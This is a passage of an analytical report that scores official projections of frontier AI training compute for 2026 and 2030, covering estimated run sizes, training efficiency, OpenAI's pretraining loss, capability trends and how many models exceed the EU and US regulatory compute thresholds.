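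In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. That page may have been slightly out of date, because it gave the world's largest AI data centre as equivalent to 700,000 H100s, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, lists one equivalent to 1.5 million. More importantly, the leading developers no longer publish the figures needed to add their models to the list, so Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is only a lower limit for the largest run as of 2026.

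One way to estimate the rest is to start from the chips. A calculation on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *My picture of the present in AI*, does this for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model with the internal name Spud. At the end of 2025 each leading company had perhaps 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing in total. Suppose that one of them gave 300 megawatts to a single training run. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s, which together perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Over three months, at 40% of peak speed, the run comes to

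4 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The forum writer considered about 10^27 FLOP reasonable for both models and thought a bit more was possible. At 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the run would use 62 times as much compute as GPT-4's training and 26 times as much as Gemini Ultra's.

The estimate is best taken as a plausible middle value, because every input is a guess about a typical run and none comes from the companies. If the developers used 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have been half as fast and the total would drop to about 6 × 10^26, barely above Grok 4's. A six-month run, or one with twice as many chips, would give 2.5 × 10^27, about 120 times GPT-4's total.

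Hardware also limits how much compute a training run can use. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, and expected Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, to more than double that by the end of 2026. At 20 runs a month, a company would need five months to train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute. At 40 a month, it would need two and a half months, or six for 100 times Gemini Ultra's compute. Developers could therefore have met either version of the target, but only by reserving most of the world's largest data centre for one model for months, while they also needed chips for experiments and for serving users.

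A data centre equal to 1.5 million H100s, running for three months at 40% of its peak, would perform 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, or about 9.5 × 10^27 with 8-bit. Colossus 2 was smaller than that earlier in the year, so a run that finished in 2026 very likely used less. With Grok 4 as the lower limit and the 8-bit figure as the upper limit, the year's largest run used between 24 and about 450 times as much compute as GPT-4. The forum estimate is towards the lower end of that range.

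Neither electricity nor money clearly rules out the upper part of that range. In the interim report, Bengio estimated that a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply could power a training run using about 100 times as much compute as GPT-4. By September 2026, the site that Epoch AI listed as the largest had about 1.1 gigawatts. Bengio also judged that the big technology companies had enough cash to scale up 2024 training runs by 100 to 1,000 times. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, so a run ten times larger would cost nearly $5 billion at the same prices, and less on newer chips.

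OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, showed that the loss fell by about 0.02 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.16 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This is only indirect evidence about training compute, but a burst of larger runs is one possible explanation, because models trained with more compute generally have a lower loss.

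Faster growth in compute can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose OpenAI's compute had grown 4x a year before 2026, and each further 4x increase lowered the loss by the same amount as before. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, compute would have to grow by 4^7, or about 16,000x, a year, which no supply of chips could support. Better methods or data must account for much of the change, unless OpenAI's compute had grown very little before 2026.

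A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In gw's account, the company then applied two years of accumulated research at once with Spud, around March 2026, and may have quickly followed it with several larger runs on chips acquired in the meantime. gw treats this as the leading explanation but does not claim to know that it is true. It is consistent with OpenAI's use of less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* predicted that the company would return to larger runs with its next flagship. If gw is right, the record jumped in 2026 after a pause, much as it had in early 2025, but this time the developer did not disclose the size of the jump.

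### Scoring the projections for the end of 2026

The next table compares each target with Grok 4, which serves as the lower limit, and with the forum estimate. A negative log score means the projection was too fast.

| Target for the end of 2026 | Log score if Grok 4 is the largest | Log score at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 40x GPT-4 (8.4 × 10^26) | −0.23 | +0.19 |
| 40x Gemini Ultra (2.0 × 10^27) | −0.60 | −0.19 |
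| 100x GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^27) | −0.62 | −0.21 |
| 100x Gemini Ultra (5.0 × 10^27) | −1.00 | −0.59 |

If nobody trained anything larger than Grok 4, all of the projections were too fast, by a factor of 1.7 to 10, and growth since GPT-4 averaged only 2.3x a year. This is the worst case for the projections, but it is unlikely because it would mean that several companies with far more chips than they had in 2025 all chose smaller training runs than xAI's.

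By the forum estimate, the answer depends on the baseline. The run used 62 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is within the interim report's range of 40x to 100x, but only 26 times as much as Gemini Ultra, which is below it. The hundredfold projection was too high on both baselines. The run fell 38% short of it measured from GPT-4, or about four months of growth at 4x a year, and 74% short measured from Gemini Ultra, or about a year of growth.

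Later models in 2026 needed only 1.6 times the forum estimate of Spud's compute to reach 100 times GPT-4's, an increase that would have taken about four months at the projected rate. To reach 100 times Gemini Ultra's compute, they needed almost four times the estimate. The projections are easier to meet because their target covers any model that a developer trains by the end of the year, including models kept for internal use, while the interim report's baseline counts only published ones. On balance, the GPT-4 version of the projection looks about right, but the version in the executive summary looks too fast, probably by a factor of 1.5 to 4.

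None of this is certain enough to count as a measured result. The interim report gives a fivefold margin of error for undisclosed models. Applying it to the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 alone gives a range from 2.6 × 10^26 to 6.5 × 10^27, or 12 to 310 times GPT-4. GPT-4 is also an undisclosed model, so its estimate carries the same margin. If the two errors are independent, the combined margin is about tenfold, and the ratio to GPT-4 could be anything from 6 to 600.

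Bengio's range of 40x to 100x was therefore far too narrow. Its ends differ by a factor of 2.5, while the margin of error on GPT-4's training compute alone spans a factor of 25. The range included some uncertainty about future growth but did not account for uncertainty about the baseline. A target in FLOP, such as "at least 2 × 10^27", would have removed the baseline uncertainty, so only the outcome would have needed estimating.

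### Why the trend still shows 5x a year

The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* does not reflect any slowdown. It still has training compute for frontier language models growing at 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use between 7 × 10^27 and 9.5 × 10^27 FLOP, depending on the starting model, or 14 to 19 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Training runs would also have reached both targets for 100x months ago.

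The 5x figure is an average over several years, so it can be correct even if the largest known run has not changed since July 2025. For example, if the largest run grew 5x a year for five years and then not at all for a sixth, a straight line fitted to all six years (on a logarithmic scale, with evenly spaced data) would still show growth of 4.4x a year. That is within Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x, so a full year without growth could have little visible effect on the estimate.

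The trend also covers more than the largest model. In its work on how long training runs last, Epoch AI counts a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by compute when it was published. Claude Opus 4 therefore counts, although its estimated compute was a third of Grok 3's. When other companies catch up with the leader, the trend among the top five keeps rising even though the record hasn't changed. Models without a compute estimate are left out of the calculation, so the closed models of 2026 don't affect the trend.

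The estimated growth rate depends on which models are compared. In the interim report's comparison, Bengio described a ten-billion-fold increase in training compute between the average notable model of 2010 and Inflection-2 in 2023. That is 5.9x a year, but the same report gives a growth rate of about 4x. Part of the difference arises because the comparison starts with an average model and ends with one near the maximum.

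Governments can reasonably use the average since 2020 to estimate how quickly compute tends to grow over many years. But the projections for 2026 were targets for a particular year, and the average is a poor guide to whether developers met them.

### What the 2030 projection now requires

The 10,000-fold projection runs to 2030, but we can already calculate how fast compute must grow from now on to meet it. The executive summary's version is stricter, requiring 10,000 times Gemini Ultra's training compute by the start of 2030, while the main text's version requires 10,000 times GPT-4's by the end of that year.

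| Largest run at the end of 2026 | Growth needed per year, lenient version | Growth needed per year, strict version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 4.5x | 10x |
| 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP (forum estimate) | 3.6x | 7.3x |
| 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP (4x a year since Grok 4) | 2.7x | 5.0x |

If the forum estimate is right, the lenient version could still be met, since it requires growth slightly below the historical rate. The strict version would require growth well above the historical rate for three years in a row. Even if frontier training compute had grown exactly 4x a year since Grok 4, it would have to grow faster to meet the strict version.

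The strict version would also be physically harder to achieve. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which appears to be the study behind the official claim of feasibility, found that a data-centre campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support a training run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, assuming the run lasts two to nine months. The lenient target of 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP is near the top of that range, but the strict target of 5 × 10^29 is above it, so a developer would have to spread the run over several sites.

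The planned hardware is roughly sufficient for training compute to grow 4x a year from GPT-4 through the end of 2027. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by then. At that growth rate, a training run at the end of 2027 would be about 780 times the size of GPT-4's and would occupy the whole site for three and a half months.

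## Why did training runs grow more slowly than expected in 2025?

In 2025 reinforcement learning gave AI developers a much cheaper way to improve their models than larger training runs, and they didn't have enough chips to do both. xAI kept the record for the largest run close to the projected trend until July, but most of the best models fell far below that trend. Epoch AI points out that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At 4x a year, training compute would have grown 32-fold over that period.

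The clearest example of the slowdown is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

### A cheaper way to improve a model

After pretraining, developers post-train a model to make it more useful. In one post-training method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Around September 2024, developers worked out how to use reinforcement learning on a larger scale to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

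Until then, pretraining had typically used 100 times as much compute as post-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, tripling the post-training compute, for an extra $4 million, helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining compute, for an extra $400 million. A dollar spent on post-training therefore bought about 100 times as much improvement. Epoch AI also estimates, very roughly, that the techniques allowed developers to cut pretraining compute by a factor of ten without losing performance, so a $22 million model could match the $202 million one.

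OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or given a smaller model so much post-training that its total training compute exceeded GPT-4.5's. But this would have required many more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and training problems that nobody had written yet. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, even though GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

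Developers could not keep scaling up post-training with little extra compute, because that depended on post-training being a tiny part of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and tripling post-training would then take as much extra compute as tripling pretraining. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that this growth could probably not continue for "much more than a year", and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

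### Did GPT-6 reverse the decline?

It very probably did, although OpenAI has not published a figure. 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company had trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each is about as fast as 2.5 H100s. If they ran for three months at 40% of their peak speed, they performed about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 × 10^27 in 8-bit.

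Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which suggests its training used a little under 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of peak hardware performance, GPT-6 would have used less compute than that only if it trained for under two months. The evidence is one secondhand report of an interview, but the forecast has a comfortable margin.

A related forecast probably underestimated growth. In late 2025, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. The estimates for GPT-6, and the earlier ones for Mythos and Spud, are all around that level, so developers may well have reached it in 2026.

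### Chips, power and money

The official reports discussed whether shortages of chips, electricity or money would slow the growth of training runs. OpenAI's record is a good test because it has disclosed the total power of the computers it uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that figure into the equivalent number of H100s. The last column below assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed.

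| End of year | Power | Capacity in H100s | Three-month run on every chip, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 15x |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 58x |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 260x |

OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, slightly more than the 16-fold growth in the projected trend of 4x a year. If OpenAI had kept giving the same share of its chips to its largest training run, its models would have stayed on that trend.

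But OpenAI could never use all its chips for one run. To match the trend in August 2025, GPT-5 would have needed about 28 times as much compute as GPT-4, which would have occupied half of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2024 for three months. Serving users took about half of the company's compute in 2025, and it also needed chips for experiments. Josh You told the publication Transformer that tying up half the chips for a single run "would be pretty irresponsible". So a shortage of chips did slow the growth of training runs in early 2025, even though the number of chips was growing about as fast as the official reports assumed. By the end of the year the shortage had eased, and a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have taken 38% of OpenAI's capacity for three months.

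Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If that continues, the computing power used in the largest training run can grow 4x a year only if the run takes a larger share of the world's chips or lasts longer. Chip supply is therefore a bigger obstacle to reaching the 2030 projection than it was to reaching the 2026 one.

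Electricity mattered mostly because large sites take time to build. OpenAI's total power supply grew more than ninefold in two years, so no general shortage stopped it from expanding. In 2025, though, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis was thought to be the only data centre large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer. Other companies would have had to link several sites, which is less efficient. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so companies that decided to build one in 2024 could not use it until 2026. The largest site now has far more capacity than the 200,000 chips that You gave as the minimum for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

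A lack of money did not limit training runs in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so it spent about $17 billion in 2025. A training run like GPT-4.5's cost somewhat under $500 million, less than 3% of that.

### How long can a training run last?

Longer training runs also contributed to past growth. Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier runs had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplied the growth in spending, about 2.6x a year, by the growth in computing per dollar, about 1.35x, and got 3.5x a year. Multiplying this by the 1.4x growth in duration gives 4.9x, close to the 5x a year that Epoch AI measures for training compute. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would slow to about 3.5x a year.

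They have to stop eventually, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better methods. Suppose that chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^g each year, and that a run of L years must finish by a fixed date. Its chips and methods are those available when it starts, so what it achieves is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. If methods improve 3x a year and chips 1.35x, then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's own estimate. On its trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027.

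The same trend implies runs of about seven and a half months by December 2026. But according to gw, outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months. If those estimates are right, runs are no longer lengthening as they did, and the largest used about half the compute the trend implied. One possible reason is faster progress in training methods, which makes waiting to start a run more attractive. If methods improved 10x a year, the best run length would be under five months.

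### Were training methods 3 to 20 times more efficient?

Besides growth in compute, Bengio projected in the interim report that training methods would become 3 to 20 times more efficient by the end of 2026, meaning that they would need between a third and a twentieth of the compute to reach the same performance. Over the three years from the end of 2023, that is a gain of 1.4x to 2.7x a year. The January 2025 report's 27-fold gain, based on 3x a year, is above that range.

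Epoch AI also estimates 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x, but that estimate probably comes from the same research as the January figure, so it can't count as independent confirmation. Patel and Han (2026) tested the rate more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took the publicly known training recipe and the best public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9x a year.

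| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, interim report | 1.4x to 2.7x | 3x to 20x |
| Bengio and colleagues, January 2025 | 3x | 27x |
| Epoch AI | 3x (2x to 6x) | 27x (8x to 216x) |
| Patel and Han | 1.9x | 7x |

By Patel and Han's rate, the interim projection is close to the middle of the range, so it passes the range check. By Epoch AI's central rate, it was slightly too slow, with a log score of +0.13 against the top of the range. The experiment used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, while GPT-4 used about two million times as much, and the researchers think that data quality may matter less for large models. They also argue that much of the research on model design was valuable because it made very large runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure as efficiency. They could test only public methods, and the leading companies keep theirs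 secret.

Neither rate clearly includes the gain from reasoning techniques. If Epoch AI is right that these techniques replaced nine tenths of the pretraining, and if the projection covers post-training methods, this change alone counts as a tenfold efficiency gain. Multiplying that by even Patel and Han's sevenfold gain gives about 70, well above the projected 20. The interim report's efficiency range was therefore reasonable for pretraining but probably too low for training as a whole.

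*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found a much faster trend, with the cost of a given level of AI performance falling 13-fold a year since 2023. But this is the cost of using a model. It also falls when chips get cheaper or developers build smaller models, so it should not be used to judge a projection about training.

### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss gives another view of efficiency. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the record and proposed that companies use this measure, also called log-perplexity, for shared safety standards. To calculate it, researchers show the model a text, take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

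According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model that scores 0.91 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40%, compared with 47% for one that scores 0.76.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a similar loss to GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. This fits the account of GPT-5, since OpenAI was improving its models mainly through post-training. If training methods did become 3x more efficient each year, OpenAI could have reached GPT-4's loss by December 2025 with a twentieth of the compute, and may have used the gain to make its models cheaper rather than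 better at prediction.

Then the loss began to fall quickly, starting with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration, but that figure depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR's researchers now give a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Compute alone can't explain even a fourfold acceleration, unless OpenAI had barely scaled up pretraining before 2026, as gw suggests.

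Researchers can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods without knowing how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published one. The data are consistent with a large gain in efficiency in 2026, but don't include a figure to compare with the interim report's range of 3 to 20.

The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of code. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can change the average loss per token even if the model is no better or worse. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, although Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly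 because its loss had kept falling in earlier years. The sevenfold figure describes one company's recovery from a plateau, so it should not be used as a growth rate for the industry.

### Was FLOP still the right thing to project?

Officials wanted compute projections mainly to predict what AI models would be able to do. In the interim report, Bengio discussed resource growth under the heading of capability progress in coming years. One way to check how well the projections served this purpose is to compare them with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score.

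| Measure | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of OpenAI's flagship | Probably fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Probably rose above GPT-4.5 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell 0.022 a year | Fell 0.156 a year from February |
| Best ECI score | Rose 14 points a year from September 2024 | No visible break in the trend |

The index rose only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Its growth more than doubled when reasoning models arrived, just as most leading developers were holding back on larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Officials would therefore have been wrong to infer from GPT-5's smaller training run that AI progress was slowing.

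For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the models 11 months apart, but at the old rate of 6 points a year, the 22-point gain would have taken nearly four years.

Then in 2026, OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but the index did not rise any faster. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-5 scored 150 in Epoch AI's data and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about a year later. That increase is close to the existing trend. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens to solve a problem, which pretraining loss does not measure. Techkoll calls this only a hypothesis, in a research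 note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss leaves out too much, noting that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Training compute is better in this respect because a full count includes every stage. But it counts a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pretraining, even though their values differed by a factor of perhaps 100 in late 2024.

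Pretraining still matters a good deal, but models also improve without it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models predicted text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (the 95% interval is 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov is unsure about, roughly half of recent progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining. In that case, officials could not have predicted that half even with a perfect projection of pretraining compute.

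Governments need projections of computing to plan electricity and chip supply, but the size of the largest training run is a poor measure for this purpose because companies use most of their chips for other work. In 2025, OpenAI's total capacity grew 4.5-fold, while the training compute of its flagship model probably fell.

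## How many models crossed the regulatory compute thresholds?

A compute threshold applies to every model above it, so regulators need to know how many models will cross it as well as how large the biggest one will be. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Public evidence suggests that far fewer exceed the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with about four by the end of 2025 and seven by December 2026. Epoch AI's central forecasts for those dates were 10 and 30. But most leading developers no longer disclose their training compute, so the additional models Epoch AI forecast may well exist.

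### What the rules count

| Rule | Threshold | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| US executive order (October 2023) | 10^26 operations | Companies that train such a model or plan to |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10^26 operations | "Controlled models", which faced export-related requirements |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | Developers of such models |

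The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

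The EU counts cumulative compute, including compute used for any activity meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. California's law similarly adds the compute a developer uses for retraining, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The rule US officials drafted under the executive order referred to a single "training run" and left unclear whether to add up successive runs. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of initial training and 2 × 10^25 of later training would pass 10^26 under cumulative counting, but might not have under the US draft.

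The rules also differ on models that a company uses only internally. Huxiu notes that the EU definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it is unclear whether the Act covers a very large model that only the developer's staff use. The US executive order had no such gap, because it applied even to companies that were only planning a large training run.

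### What officials expected

US officials published a number for companies rather than models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The rule would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, planned to do so within six months, or had a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak speed performs 10^26 operations in 29 days.

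The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded these thresholds at the time. It expected the number to grow but gave no figure for later years, and noted that the department could limit the growth by updating the thresholds. So wide a range was likely to contain the true number, but it is surprising from an agency that had sent a mandatory survey to the leading developers that January. Zero was probably already too low, because xAI's site in Memphis had reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. Together, those chips can perform up to 2 × 10^20 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic.

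The bureau also wrote that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*. That page projected that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing 4x a year, but the bureau did not repeat this projection. Growth at that rate from Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have reached the threshold around June 2024. The first model above it in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, in February 2025, so the projection was about eight months too early, or two months if we count from the end of 2024. Grok 3 used 4.6 times the threshold compute, which put the largest run back above the trend.

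The EU AI Act gives no expected number of models. Erben and colleagues thought legislators probably chose the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models of the time. When the Council and Parliament agreed on the Act in December 2023, four models were above the threshold by Epoch AI's current estimates: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Eighteen months later there were 33. Erben and colleagues concluded that the threshold "would capture too many models", including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and recommended raising it to 10^26. They thought compute thresholds worked best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

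### Epoch AI's forecast

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The forecast covers "notable" models, which qualify through state-of-the-art results, many citations, wide use, high cost or historical importance. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the largest training run of each year, by multiplying the cost of the computing cluster, the computing power per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario these grow by about 3x, 1.3x and 1.13x a year. Together that makes 4.4x, close to the past trend of 4.6x that the scenario was designed to continue.
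2. Estimate how other models compare with the largest one. Epoch AI took the spread of model sizes from 2010 to 2024, when a few models were near the top and many were far below it. It then adjusted the spread to fit the number of models it expected to have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.
3. Estimate how many notable models developers will release each year, assuming growth of 18% a year.
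4. Draw that many models at random from the spread, and count how many are above the threshold.

Two alternative scenarios change the cost of the largest cluster, the total number of models, and the number near the top:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
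| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The count grows so quickly because the threshold stays fixed while the largest training runs keep growing. In 2025, only models close to the largest could pass 10^26 FLOP. On the median trend, the largest run at the start of 2030 would use about 8,000 times that much compute, and an average notable model would pass the threshold. Even in the conservative scenario, where spending on the largest cluster stops growing, the count reaches 61, because developers keep releasing models of a size that used to be rare.

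Several of these inputs are uncertain. The spread of model sizes varied so much from year to year that using data from 2010 or 2017 alone could change the predicted counts by up to a factor of two. In the first years, the result depends most on how many models use nearly as much compute as the largest training run, and Epoch AI calls the historical trend in that number weak. Epoch AI also had to cut the cost of the largest cluster in its median scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion, because its first draft implied an implausible amount of electricity use in 2030. Even after that change, training would need around 50 gigawatts, half the capacity Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centres to have.

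Epoch AI also tested its approach on past data. Its predictions of how many new models would pass each of the four highest thresholds in 2024 were off by an average of five using data up to 2022, and 8.5 using data up to 2019. These results are fairly good, but the test used a simpler method than the actual forecast, extending the trend in training compute directly instead of building it up from spending and hardware. An average error of five is also large compared with a forecast of 10 models for 2026.

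For a regulator, the figure of 235 for 2030 is probably too low, because it counts only notable models, and many models above the threshold won't be notable. In May 2025, at least 324 models were above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were both notable and had a specific compute estimate. The largest run at the time used about 4,600 times that much compute. By 2030, the largest run would exceed 10^26 FLOP by a similar factor, so if the ratio of 324 to 84 still held, 235 notable models would mean about 900 models in all.

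### The other forecast

Epoch AI knew of only one other detailed forecast, published about a month earlier, in April 2025. It covers foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks), whether or not they are notable. It starts with the total compute that developers devote to training and divides it among models of different sizes. Its 90% intervals for the number of models by the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

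In both forecasts, the counts rise faster each year, but the levels differ. Epoch AI's median is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. With steady percentage growth between those dates, the count would be about 137 at the end of 2028, near the top of the other forecast's interval. Epoch AI counts only notable models, so the actual gap is larger.

No government document is known to cite either forecast, so their errors should not count against official advice. Epoch AI did have some contact with officials on its forecast, and thanks Mayank Adlakha of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for support and input throughout the project. Alexander Erben, who commented on a draft, was also lead author on the study for the Commission, which Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI co-wrote.

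### The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP

The most detailed public list of models above the EU threshold is Epoch AI's, compiled in mid-2025. Its researchers reviewed every recent release from companies with enough hardware to train such a model, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance. To find models from lesser-known developers, they searched test results and leaderboards, including some focused on China, for unusually high scores. They also checked the most popular large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

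Twelve developers made the 33 models. OpenAI accounts for eight, Google for six and Anthropic for five, so three companies made more than half. Epoch AI grades the evidence for each model:

| Grade of evidence | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Grok 3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large |
| Speculative, with a compute figure | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
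| Speculative, without a figure | 8 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora |

For the last eight models, Epoch AI inferred only that the training compute was probably above 10^25 FLOP. It included OpenAI's video generator Sora because Sora did better in user comparisons than Meta's Movie Gen, which was slightly below the threshold, and because OpenAI had the hardware for a larger run.

Twelve of the 25 models with a compute figure are between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modest error could move them below the threshold. Two of these, Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, are exactly at the threshold of 10^25. Inflection, the company that made them, reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, but the Act applies only above that number. Inflection also said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which works out to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 did better on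 tests than Inflection-2.

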